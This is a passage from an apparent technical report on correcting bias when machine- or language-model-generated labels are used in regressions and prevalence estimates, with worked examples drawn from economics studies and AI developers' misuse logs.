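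The validation sample must also resemble the rest of the data. The true values must be missing at random, meaning that checked and unchecked records do not differ in their true values after accounting for everything observed about them. To test what happens when this fails, Proctor and colleagues divided the country into a checkerboard and took the validation sample from squares of one colour. When the squares were 1,600 km wide, the correction achieved almost nothing. The median bias for explanatory variables was 24 percent, and the share of intervals containing the ground-truth slope fell to 19 percent.

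The results for the four papers are less clear than those from the simulations. In the pollution study, multiple imputation removed about 60 percent of the bias. In the Brazilian one it removed 83 percent, but the standard error rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The corrected effect nearly matched the one from the better measurement, which was four times its standard error, but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Correction greatly changed the published findings of the other two papers, and no better measurement exists to show whether the changes were right. The Ugandan correction deserves some caution, because the error terms that Proctor and colleagues estimated imply a slightly negative uncorrected effect, when it was in fact 0.23. They could not estimate the errors with the same controls as the effect because the surveys had visited different places each time.

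All of this concerns predictions on a continuous scale. Proctor and colleagues note that the method needs changes to handle yes-or-no labels, because the noise in step 2 would turn a 0 or a 1 into a number in between.

### Different models and prompts gave different estimates

A researcher who labels text with a language model must choose the model and the prompt. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested how much these choices matter. They gave descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress to four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano) and asked for each bill's policy topic. They varied the prompt in ways that should make no difference, such as the answer format it requested or whether it told the model to act as an expert. For every combination of model and prompt, they regressed the topic on facts about the bill, such as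 its sponsor's party.

The estimates varied widely in size and statistical significance. For health bills, the difference between Democratic sponsors and others ran from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points across the middle 90 percent of combinations of model and prompt. For bills about government operations, it ran from −1.4 to +0.3 points, so the choice of model and prompt could decide which party appeared to sponsor more of them. Ludwig and colleagues report 15 pairings of a topic with a fact about the bill, and only this one has a range that clearly includes both positive and negative values.

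They also found sign reversals when models labelled financial headlines as good or bad news for a company. The estimated relationship between good news and the share price over the next ten days ranged from −1.6 to +1.2. But those regressions let the effect of good news depend on the model's rating of how big the news was, so the sign of this coefficient is less meaningful than it seems, because it describes only good news of zero magnitude.

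Trained people had already labelled the bills, so Ludwig and colleagues could also compare the estimates with those from human labels. They drew samples of 5,000 bills and counted how often the 95 percent confidence interval contained the slope from the human labels. For GPT-4o, it did so 92 percent of the time in the median regression, close to the intended 95 percent, but 64 percent of the time or less in the worst twentieth of regressions. The median for GPT-5-nano was 78 percent, lower than the 82 percent for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Correcting the estimates with 250 of the human labels brought the median to about 93 percent for every model.

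They explain that when the outcome is imputed, the bias equals the slope from regressing the label's errors on the explanatory variables. A model can label most bills correctly and still give a wrong slope if its few mistakes fall mainly on one party's bills, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

These models are all small or old by now, and stronger ones probably disagree less about what a bill is about. But agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because, as Ludwig and colleagues point out, language models share much of their training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. Two prompts can also produce the same wrong label. A researcher can also try prompts until one gives the desired result.

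### Regressions on safety logs

None of these researchers studied misuse logs, but the formulas apply to any yes-or-no label. Suppose an analyst in the running example wants to know whether misuse leads to harm, which the developer measures by later complaints from victims. If misuse truly raises the chance of a complaint by 12 percentage points and the classifier's errors are non-differential, complaints will be only 1 percentage point more common after flagged conversations than after unflagged ones.

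Now suppose that misuse has no effect on complaints, but the innocent conversations that the classifier wrongly flags are often about bitter personal disputes. These conversations lead to complaints 1.1 points more often than other innocent conversations do. Flagged conversations will again lead to complaints 1 point more often than unflagged ones. An analyst who divided by 0.083 to undo the shrinkage would report a 12-point effect that doesn't exist. The analyst couldn't distinguish the two situations from the flags and complaints alone.

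Which errors matter most depends on precision. Farahat's general formula gives each kind of differential error a weight. In the remote-work data, missed jobs had a weight of about a half, because precision was high and the model missed so many. In the running example, a difference in complaints between caught and missed misuse would have a weight below 1 percent, while a difference between wrongly flagged and other innocent conversations would have a weight of 92 percent. So for a rare kind of misuse, the analyst should first examine what the false positives have in common. If one language model labels both the misuse and the harm from the same conversation, the false positives likely share something in the text that misled the model on both labels.

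An analyst who regresses flags on the model version is in a better position, because the developer knows the version of every conversation and only the outcome is imputed. If error rates are constant, ordinary linear regression only slightly underestimates the difference between versions. But many analysts would use logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome, and it gives odds ratios. For rare events, these are almost the same as ratios of rates, so the false positives in the running example would hide most of any change.

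Differential error is the greater danger here too. A new version that writes longer answers or attracts different users can change the classifier's false positive rate, and even a tiny change in that rate can outweigh a real change in misuse. If a developer uses the classifier to train the new version or to ban users, misbehaviour may also shift towards forms that the classifier misses, much as landholders in Brazil moved to clearings under 6.25 hectares. TeBlunthuis and colleagues give the same warning about classifiers that forums already use for moderation. With such a shift, flags would fall by more than misbehaviour did, and the analyst would count the difference as an improvement. To detect these errors, someone has to read conversations from both versions, including some that the classifier did not flag.

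## Correcting with a random sample of checked records

A researcher can have people check a random sample of the records that a classifier has labelled, estimate how far off its labels are on average, and correct for that difference. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, argue for doing this whenever a random sample is feasible. They treat the true value of every unchecked record as missing data. The 250 human labels that corrected most of Ludwig and colleagues' confidence intervals worked this way.

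The idea comes from older statistical work on missing data, and several groups have recently applied it to machine-made labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, presented a version called design-based supervised learning for social scientists who label documents with language models. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, show that such methods are special cases of a general missing-data theory. They extend the theory to common problems in economics and call the result MAR-S (missing at random structured data). All of these methods estimate the average of a yes-or-no label with nearly the same calculation.

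### The estimator for an average

The calculation is easiest to follow for a common property. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to know what share of the one million conversations ask for medical advice. The true share is 20 percent, and the classifier is as good as before, with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Average the imputed labels over all the conversations. The classifier flags 180,000 of the 200,000 medical conversations and 8,000 of the others, so the average is 18.8 percent.
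2. Draw 1,000 conversations at random and have people read them. On average, this sample will contain 20 medical conversations that the classifier missed and 8 others that it wrongly flagged.
3. For each checked conversation, subtract the imputed label from the reference label, and average the results. A miss counts as +1, a false flag as −1 and a correct label as 0, so the average is (20 − 8) / 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points.
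4. Add the averages from steps 1 and 3, which gives 20.0 percent.

As a formula, this is

estimate = average imputed label in all records + average of (reference label − imputed label) in checked records

If some records were more likely to be checked than others, the errors need weights. Suppose people read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations instead. A flagged conversation has a 1 in 376 chance of being checked and an unflagged one has a 1 in 1,624 chance, so each checked conversation represents 376 or 1,624 conversations. The readers will find about 21 false flags and 12 misses. Without weights, the correction would be (12 − 21) / 1,000, or −0.9 points, which wrongly lowers the estimate to 17.9 percent. With weights, it is (12 × 1,624 − 21 × 376) / 1,000,000, or about +1.2 points, which is right.

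The general formula gives each record a corrected value and averages these values over all records:

corrected value = imputed label + (checked / checking probability) × (reference label − imputed label)

Here "checked" is 1 for a record that someone has read and 0 otherwise, so an unchecked record keeps its imputed label.

### Why the classifier can be wrong in any way

A record's error, e, is its reference label minus its imputed label. If the record has probability π of being checked, it contributes e/π to the correction when it is checked and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is π × e/π = e. Adding e to the imputed label gives the reference label, whatever the imputed label was.

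This argument holds regardless of how the classifier works. Its errors can be differential and can depend on the true value. Even a classifier that flagged conversations by coin toss would give a noisy estimate that is right on average. Multiple imputation, by contrast, fills in the missing values with a regression, which may have the wrong form. The assumptions here are about how the researcher chose the records to check, which the researcher controls.

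Carlson and Dell require every record to have a known, nonzero probability of being checked. This probability may depend on things the researcher observed beforehand, such as the flag or the month, but not on anything else related to the true value. A simple random draw meets these conditions. A reader who skips conversations that turn out to be hard to judge violates them, because the chance of a check then depends on the content of the text. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of record that has no chance of being checked.

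The imputed labels also must not depend on which records people checked. If a developer tries fifty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 1,000 checked conversations, the classifier will be more accurate on those conversations than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Egami and colleagues avoid this by dividing the records into groups and training the model for each group only on checked records from the other groups. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) shows that such a model doesn't have to be right, as long as it approaches some fixed rule as the data grow.

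Finally, the reference labels have to be right, or at least meet a standard the researcher is willing to defend. Meeting this requirement is a separate problem when experts disagree about how to label a conversation.

Egami and colleagues tested the correction on 17 labelling tasks, using a language model called Flan-UL2 and 100 reference labels for each task. The model was 78 percent accurate at detecting misinformation. The uncorrected share was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95 percent confidence interval contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time. The correction removed the bias, and the interval then contained the true share 96 percent of the time. The model was only 57 percent accurate at detecting toxic text, and the uncorrected share was off by 35 points. The correction removed that bias too, but using the model barely improved the estimate. The corrected estimate's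 typical error was 4.9 points, against 5.0 for an estimate from the 100 reference labels alone.

### How much the imputed labels add

A developer with 1,000 randomly chosen, carefully read conversations could ignore the classifier and count the medical ones. That estimate would also be right on average. The only reason to add the imputed labels is to make the estimate more precise.

In the medical example, the count alone has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. With the imputed labels, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the correction, because the average over a million labels has a standard error of only 0.04 points. The correction averages 1,000 values, almost all of them zero, with a variance of 0.028 − 0.012², so the standard error is 0.53 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 19.0 to 21.0 percent, compared with 17.5 to 22.5 percent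 for the count alone. A developer would have to read about 5,700 conversations to get an interval this narrow without the classifier.

Carlson and Dell take a general formula for this comparison from Broska, Howes and Van Loon. The effective sample size is the number of checked records that would give the same precision without any imputed labels. If n is the number of checked records, N the total number and ρ the correlation between the reference label and the prediction,

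effective sample size = n × N / [n + (N − n) × (1 − ρ²)]

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n / (1 − ρ²). The precision therefore depends on the number of records people check, and hardly at all on the share of the log they check, so a developer with ten million conversations needs about as many checks as one with a million.

The table shows the formula's results for classifiers of different quality, again with 1,000 checked conversations from a log in which 20 percent of conversations have the property.

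| Sensitivity | Specificity | Labels that are correct | ρ² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 86% | 0.34 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 99% | 97.2% | 0.83 | 5,900 |
| 95% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 0.91 | 11,500 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.98 | 54,000 |

(The second row is slightly above the 5,700 calculated earlier because the formula assumes that the labels enter as the best available probabilities, here 0.96 for a flagged conversation and 0.02 for an unflagged one, instead of as 1 and 0.)

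An 86 percent accurate classifier improves the estimate only as much as 500 extra checks would. From the second row to the third, halving both error rates nearly doubles the effective sample size, the same gain as from 1,000 more checks. A developer should therefore improve the classifier if halving its errors costs less than having people read another 1,000 conversations. This comparison depends on ρ, which nobody knows in advance, but a small pilot sample can give a rough value.

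Carlson and Dell recommend starting with a couple of hundred careful checks for a yes-or-no label on text, then improving the classifier or adding checks if the estimate is too noisy. In the medical example, 200 checks would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is enough to tell 20 percent from 25 but not from 21. They also estimated the share of about 2,000 old newspaper articles that discussed politics, using different numbers of checks. A 92 percent accurate neural network gave narrower intervals than a 77 percent accurate keyword search, and the gap closed as the share of checked articles rose from 5 to 50 percent.

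A small sample creates a different problem when the classifier is very accurate. The classifier in the last row gets 28 labels in 10,000 wrong, so more than half of all samples of 200 would contain no errors. In those samples, the correction would be zero, and the usual formula would give it a standard error of zero. That standard error would understate the uncertainty, so the developer would need a method designed for small counts.

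A poor classifier can even make the estimate worse than the count alone. With a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 80 percent, the standard error in the medical example is 1.45 points with the imputed labels and 1.26 without them. The remedy is to give the labels less weight. The estimator can also be written as

estimate = average reference label in checked records + λ × (average imputed label in all records − average imputed label in checked records)

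With λ = 1, this is the same estimator as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the classifier. The term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. The researcher can therefore choose the λ that gives the smallest standard error. For the poor classifier, the best λ is about 0.38, which lowers the standard error to 1.14 points.

### Regressions

When the imputed label is the outcome of a regression, the researcher replaces each label with its corrected value and runs the regression as usual. The corrected values can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. If each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, a checked conversation that the classifier missed gets a corrected value of 1,000, one that it wrongly flagged gets −999, and nearly all others stay at 0 or 1. These values are meaningful only when averaged. This is enough for a regression,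 which uses only averages, but as Carlson and Dell point out, the corrected values are not predictions for individual records.

An imputed explanatory variable needs more care because the formula for the slope contains the variable's square as well as its product with the outcome. The researcher has to correct the square separately, by comparing the squared reference label with a prediction of that square in the checked records, because squaring a corrected value of 1,000 would give a million. A yes-or-no label doesn't need a separate correction, because 1 and 0 are their own squares and the same corrected value can be used for the label and its square.

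Either way, the correction removes differential error even if no one knows what caused it. In the Uganda study, where the estimated effect of electricity on wealth nearly doubled after multiple imputation, a random sample of surveyed villages could have shown which estimate was right. Researchers using satellite images seldom have such a sample. Text is easier to check, because a person can usually judge it by reading it.

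The correction makes comparisons over time much less precise. If the developer checks 1,000 conversations in each of two months, the difference between the corrected shares of medical conversations has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. The difference between the uncorrected shares has a standard error of only 0.055 points, but it is reliable only if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Avoiding that assumption makes the standard error more than 13 times as large. A change of half a point would stand out in the uncorrected shares, but the corrected shares would be too noisy to detect it, and the checks couldn't show whether it came from the users or from a small shift in the classifier's errors.

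### An index built from many labels

Economists often combine thousands of labels into one number per month or year and use that number in a regression. Nobody can check a whole year of newspapers, so there is no checked value to compare the number with. Carlson and Dell's main contribution is a way to correct these numbers by checking individual articles.

Carlson and Dell demonstrate their method on Baker, Bloom and Davis's 2016 economic policy uncertainty index. The index measures the share of newspaper articles that discuss uncertainty about economic policy, and the original version found those articles by searching for keywords. Baker and colleagues also had people read and label a random sample of articles. Carlson and Dell used half of those labels to train a small neural network and the other half to correct a yearly index for 1985 to 2010, with nine unchecked articles for every checked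 one.

The keyword search labelled 65.3 percent of articles correctly and the network 81.5 percent. In many years the uncorrected index was somewhat too low. Correcting it made the confidence intervals much wider, because the uncorrected intervals had left out the uncertainty about the labels' errors. The network's corrected index had narrower intervals than both the keyword search's and an index based on the human labels alone.

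When the index becomes an explanatory variable, a second correction is necessary. The error that remains in a corrected yearly average comes from the random choice of articles, so it plausibly behaves like classical error and still pulls the slope towards zero. The researcher can estimate its variance from the checked sample and subtract it. With one explanatory variable,

corrected slope = covariance of index and outcome / (variance of index − variance of its error)

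For example, suppose a developer estimates a monthly share with a standard error of 0.53 points, and the true share varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 1 point. Without the subtraction, a regression slope on that share would be 22 percent too small.

Carlson and Dell used this method to re-estimate how policy uncertainty affects employment growth at firms that are more or less exposed to government policy. When they corrected the index but skipped the second step, the estimated effect was too close to zero, as expected. The uncorrected index gave about the same effect as the full correction because its biases roughly cancelled out, which nobody could have known without the human labels. But its confidence intervals were too narrow, so the original finding was less certain than it looked, though the reanalysis doesn't overturn it.

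### Choosing which records to check

In a simple random sample, most of the checked records are ones the classifier labelled correctly. For a fixed number of checks, the estimate is most precise when each record's chance of being checked is proportional to the typical size of its error, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The researcher can't know this size before checking, but can look for something that indicates it.

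In the medical example, the flag is a poor sign of which labels are wrong. About 4.3 percent of flagged conversations are mislabeled, compared with 2.5 percent of unflagged ones. Given the square roots of these rates, the developer should check flagged conversations about 1.3 times as often, but this would hardly change the standard error. Checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations would raise the standard error from 0.53 to about 0.6 points, because too few checks would go to the unflagged conversations, where most of the errors are.

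Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, used disagreement between models instead. They had four small OpenAI models, each with three prompts, label news headlines about companies as positive, neutral or negative, and tested whether good news predicts a company's share price return in the following month. The data covered 107,495 combinations of company and month, and they limited checking to 5 percent of these. They used 40 percent of the checks on a random pilot sample, from which they estimated how errors rise with disagreement and how much weight to give each model and prompt. They then used the remaining checks mainly where the models disagreed, while giving every record some chance of being checked.

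The twelve uncorrected estimates of the effect ranged from 0.083 to 0.226. The human labels alone gave 0.561, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 1.15. The combined method gave a more precise estimate of 0.312, with an interval about half as long, from 0.01 to 0.61. But this interval still contains all twelve uncorrected estimates, so it does not by itself rule any of them out. One of the two researchers produced all the human labels, reading the headlines without seeing the models' answers.

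Choosing which records to check was probably not the main source of the gain, since the checking probabilities varied only from 3.5 to 7.9 percent. In Duan and Pelger's simulations, targeting the checks helped most when the models were accurate on ordinary inputs and badly wrong on unusual ones. With perfect knowledge of where the errors were, targeting the checks and weighting the models together shortened the intervals by 62 percent compared with human labels alone. The version that learned where the errors were from a pilot of 125 records shortened them by only 10 percent, and those intervals contained the true value 88 percent of the time instead of 95. In the other simulations, learning from a pilot worked much better, giving intervals about 31 percent shorter with correct coverage. Weighting clearly mattered, because when Duan and Pelger gave the three simulated models equal weights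 that added up to one and checked records at random, the intervals were about three times as long as with human labels alone.

Disagreement between models is also a weak guide to errors they share. If every model mislabels the same kind of conversation in the same way, the method will rarely select such conversations for people to check. The estimate is still right on average as long as each one has some chance of being selected, but the few that people check will have large weights and make the estimate noisier.

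### What a safety team would have to do

Carlson and Dell, Egami and colleagues, and Duan and Pelger tested these methods on newspapers, bills, headlines and social media posts, not on safety logs. But the methods' assumptions carry over directly to safety logs, because they concern only how people choose and read the records.

A safety team would have to draw its sample from the same traffic that the published rate describes, including unflagged conversations. Human reviews of flagged conversations, which a developer may already have, are not enough. In the medical example, they would find the 8,000 false flags but none of the 20,000 misses. A developer who used them to correct the share would lower it from 18.8 to 18.0 percent, further from the true 20 percent. Dell and Rambachan make the same objection to social scientists who check only texts containing certain keywords and then apply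 the classifier to all texts.

The team would also have to record each conversation's probability of being drawn, and read every conversation it draws. It should write down what counts as a case before anyone starts reading, and hide the classifier's label from the readers so that it can't influence them. The team can't also use the conversations it used to write or tune the grader's prompt as the checked sample, unless it splits them into groups as Egami and colleagues do.

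Privacy rules may prevent some conversations from being checked. OpenAI's deployment simulation left out business customers, among others. A checked sample with the same exclusions could correct the rate for the remaining users, but not for all users.

The amount of checking needed depends on how many rates the team publishes. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A reader could judge each conversation for all 20 at once, but some categories would still have few informative checks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) proposes using data from all the tasks to learn how to improve a model's predictions, then correcting each task's estimate with that task's own checked records. If the first step goes wrong, the estimates become less precise but not systematically biased.

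Checking 1,000 random records would be nearly useless for estimating the misuse rate in the running example, which is 0.1 percent. The sample would contain one real case on average, and the corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, more than three times the rate itself. Estimating rates this low requires a different sampling plan.

The team would also need a new sample for each period. Carlson and Dell note that they could not keep the policy uncertainty index up to date in real time without assuming that the classifier's errors are stable, because nobody can check articles before they are written. A developer who checks conversations in March and uses the result to correct the rate for June makes the same assumption.

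## Correcting with estimated or modelled error rates

Checking a random sample only works if someone can find out the true label of each record in it. In *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, Christensen and Hansen (2026) argue that economists usually lack the extensive validation data this approach needs. They recommend methods that start from an estimate of how often the classifier is wrong, or from a statistical model of its mistakes.

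Often the true labels and the outcome are in different datasets. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) mentions a study that used a classifier to infer charity donors' race from their names. North Carolina voter registrations list self-reported ethnicity, which the researchers could use to measure how often the classifier was wrong. But the registrations contain nothing about donations, so the researchers could not compare the donors' true and inferred labels.

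In other cases the people who analyse the labels never see the validation data. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem in medical research, where one team builds and validates a model that extracts facts about patients and another team analyses the results. It proposes that the first team publish the summary statistics the second needs to correct for the model's errors. Similarly, outside researchers who study an AI developer's misuse rates can't read users' conversations, but the developer could publish its classifier's error rates and the number of records used to estimate each one.

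### The right width around the wrong centre

Suppose a researcher regresses an outcome on a yes-or-no label whose errors are few and unrelated to the outcome. Christensen and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work by Christensen, Hansen and two co-authors, which shows that in large samples the estimated slope is biased but varies from sample to sample about as much as it would with the true labels. The usual 95 percent confidence interval therefore has the right width but is shifted by the bias.

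With a single label and no control variables, the centre is

true slope × (1 − false flags / flagged records − misses / unflagged records)

The factor in brackets is the same as precision + NPV − 1, which appeared earlier, but written with counts.

More data narrows the interval without moving its centre, so what matters is the size of the shift relative to the sampling error. In the theorem, this depends on the square root of the number of records multiplied by the share of all records that are false flags. (Misses enter in the same way, but hardly matter when true cases are rare.)

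Christensen and colleagues simulated 8,000 records, half of them true cases, with a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.56 percent of all records and missed another 0.56 percent. The product is then 0.5, compared with about 10 in the misuse example. Although the classifier was almost 99 percent accurate, the uncorrected interval contained the true coefficient in only about 15 percent of simulations. When they doubled the error rates, the interval never contained it.

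### An explicit correction, and what it did to the remote-work wage gap

The first remedy is to estimate the shift and undo it:

corrected slope = uncorrected slope × (1 + false flags / flagged records + misses / unflagged records)

With control variables, this becomes a matrix formula, but the idea is the same. The researcher needs only the two error shares and the number of records used to measure them. The researcher uses that number to widen the confidence interval to account for uncertainty about the error shares.

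Christensen and colleagues applied the correction to 16,315 job advertisements for hotel and restaurant work in San Diego, using the remote-work labels from Hansen and colleagues. The model had labelled 2.4 percent of the advertisements as remote. Based on a check of 1,000 postings, an estimated 0.9 percent of all postings were wrongly labelled remote, and Christensen and colleagues assumed that an equal share were remote jobs the model had missed. So about three in eight of the jobs labelled remote were probably not remote, and the correction multiplies the slope by about 1.38.

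| Regression of log wage on remote work | Uncorrected | Explicit correction | Bootstrap correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.649 (0.600 to 0.697) | 0.897 (0.668 to 1.126) | 0.899 (0.752 to 1.062) |
| Controls for occupation and full-time work | 0.364 (0.322 to 0.406) | 0.521 (0.366 to 0.677) | 0.520 (0.413 to 0.643) |

The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals. Because the outcome is the logarithm of the wage, 0.649 means that advertised pay was about 91 percent higher for remote jobs, and 0.897 means about 145 percent higher. Neither number is the effect of working remotely on pay, because remote jobs also tend to be in different occupations. A restaurant chain's remote jobs, for example, are probably in its offices rather than its kitchens. Controlling for broad occupation removes over 40 percent of the gap.

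The corrected interval in the first row is nearly five times as wide as the uncorrected one. Almost all of the extra width comes from the check of 1,000 postings, which found only about nine false flags, too few to estimate their frequency precisely.

The last column comes from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by simulating many new datasets from the original one. Christensen and colleagues simulate both a true label and an imputed label for each record, with errors at the measured rates, because an ordinary bootstrap would treat the imputed labels as true. They then run the regression on the simulated imputed labels, measure how far the estimated slope is from the one they built into the simulation, and correct the original estimate by that amount. In their simulations where half the records were true cases, the full version of this method produced intervals that contained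 the true coefficient 93 to 95 percent of the time.

The explicit correction is an approximation that assumes errors are rare relative to the flagged records, but here three in eight flags are wrong. Dividing by the exact factor, 1 − 0.375 − 0.009, would give a slope of about 1.05 instead of 0.90. Both intervals in the table include 1.05, though the bootstrap interval only just does. In Christensen and colleagues' hardest simulation, where only 5 percent of records were true cases, the explicit correction left more than a quarter of the bias, and its intervals contained the true value 85 percent of the time.

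The approximation breaks down when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, misuse raised the chance of a complaint by 12 percentage points, but the uncorrected regression found an effect of 1 point. About 92 percent of the flags are false, so the explicit correction multiplies by 1.92 and gives 1.9 points. Dividing by the exact factor of 0.083 gives the correct 12 points. But if the analyst believes that specificity is 99.1 percent when it is 99.0 percent, exact division gives 5.7 points.

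The correction also requires the errors to be unrelated to the outcome. In Farahat's study of LinkedIn postings, about two thirds of the bias came from which remote jobs the model missed rather than how many, so correcting only for the number of misses would have removed roughly a third of it. Duan and Pelger likewise warn that errors that depend on the text can invalidate an analysis, so they prefer to check some of the records in the analysis itself.

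### Estimating the errors and the effect together

The second remedy needs no checked records. The researcher specifies a statistical model of both the outcome and the labelling errors, then estimates the effect and the error rates together by fitting the model to the data. *MLBC*, an R package, includes a demonstration with 1,000 simulated records. Half are true cases, the true effect is 2, and a random 20 percent of the labels are wrong. Ordinary regression estimates the effect at 1.25 (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.41), while joint estimation gives 1.98 (1.78 to 2.18).

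The shape of the data provides information about the errors. In the demonstration, outcomes form a bell curve around 1 for non-cases and around 3 for true cases. If the labels were accurate, outcomes for the unflagged records would form a single symmetrical curve. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, the unflagged records include some true cases, whose higher outcomes make the curve lopsided. The computer can use this lopsidedness to estimate how many records are in the wrong group.

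The demonstration is a favourable case because its invented outcomes follow bell curves. Real outcomes can be lopsided for reasons other than misclassification. For example, a few on-site jobs with very high salaries could look like remote jobs that the classifier missed, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

This approach would not help an analyst who studies complaints about misuse. A conversation either leads to a complaint or doesn't, so the complaint rate fully describes the distribution of complaints in each group of conversations. If 2 percent of flagged conversations lead to complaints, that could be because every flagged conversation carries a 2 percent risk, or because 8 percent of them carry a 25 percent risk and the others carry none. The analyst would need error rates from another source, or a more continuous outcome, such as the amount of money victims lost.

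### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Developers mostly publish rates, not regression slopes, and for a rate there is a simpler correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It comes from solving the earlier equation, apparent prevalence = f + J × p, for the prevalence p. Subtracting the false positive rate f from both sides and dividing by Youden's index, J, gives

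prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.001. The formula recovers the true misuse rate of 0.1 percent from a flagged share almost eleven times as high, without anyone reading a conversation from the log. It fails only if J is zero, as it is for a classifier that never flags anything.

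The calculation assumed that the developer knows both error rates exactly. The table shows how the result changes if the developer assumes slightly different rates for the same classifier and the same 10,890 flags.

| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 90% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 90% | 0.21% |
| 99.0% | 80% | 0.11% |
| 99.0% | 100% | 0.09% |

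A mistake of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while a mistake of ten points in sensitivity changes it by only about a tenth. Specificity matters more because the numerator is the small difference between 1.089 percent and 1 percent, and specificity determines the second number. For the medical conversations in the last section, which make up 20 percent of the log, the same two mistakes in specificity would give estimates of 19.9 and 20.1 percent.

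As with the calculator-hacking grader, the flagged share sets a minimum for specificity, here about 98.91 percent. A developer who gets a negative rate has either assumed a specificity that is too low or measured it on too few conversations, and replacing the rate with zero would hide the problem.

Measuring specificity precisely enough requires people to read many conversations. Suppose they read 1,000 that are not misuse and count how many the classifier flags. The corrected misuse rate then has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points and is negative about 42 percent of the time. To get a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 percent, the developer would need about 200,000 such conversations. The estimate from 1,000 conversations is too imprecise to distinguish a misuse rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, but it is still usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected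 rate, which is almost one percentage point too high.

### The formula's return for language-model judges

In 2025 and 2026, researchers took up the Rogan–Gladen formula again to correct scores from language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If a is the apparent prevalence among n judged records, p the corrected prevalence, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of checked non-cases and cases, the variance is approximately

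[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

The first term comes from the judged records and shrinks as the judge grades more of them. The other two come from the checked records. Simulations used a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones. The resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, whatever that rate was.

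The variance formula also shows how to divide the checks between cases and non-cases. The paper gives a rule based on the flagged share and a small pilot sample. In the misuse example, this rule gives about 29 non-cases for every case, but minimising the variance directly gives about 330. The difference arises because the rule uses the flagged share in place of the true rate, and here the flagged share is eleven times the true rate. A safety team should therefore measure specificity on far more records than the rule gives.

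#### Comparisons with prediction-powered estimates

The main advantage of Rogan–Gladen over the prediction-powered correction in the last section is that the checked records don't have to contain the same share of true cases as the rest of the data. Suppose a safety team's classifier flags 1.1 percent of a log, and the team tests it on 500 misuse conversations and 500 innocent ones that it did not draw at random from that log. The classifier misses 50 of the misuse conversations and wrongly flags 5 of the innocent ones. The prediction-powered correction would add the average error, (50 − 5) / 1,000 or 4.5 percentage points, to the flagged share, giving a misuse rate of 5.6 percent. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the sensitivity of 90 percent and specificity of 99 percent estimated from the same test set, gives 0.1 percent, though with a standard error of half a percentage point.

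This advantage depends on measurement stability, the assumption that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the test set as in the log. If innocent conversations in the test set are harder to judge than those in the log, the measured specificity will be too low and the corrected misuse rate may well be negative.

The prediction-powered estimate is usually the better choice for a developer who has a random sample from the same log. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate whenever the judge makes any mistakes. With yes-or-no labels, choosing the weight λ on the imputed labels to minimise the variance makes the prediction-powered estimate as precise as any standard method can be. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for the medical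 example with 1,000 random checks.

| Classifier | Human count alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Prediction-powered, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 70% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 1.26 | 2.61 | 1.45 | 1.14 |

With a good classifier the choice barely matters. With the poor one, Rogan–Gladen has twice the standard error of simply counting the human labels.

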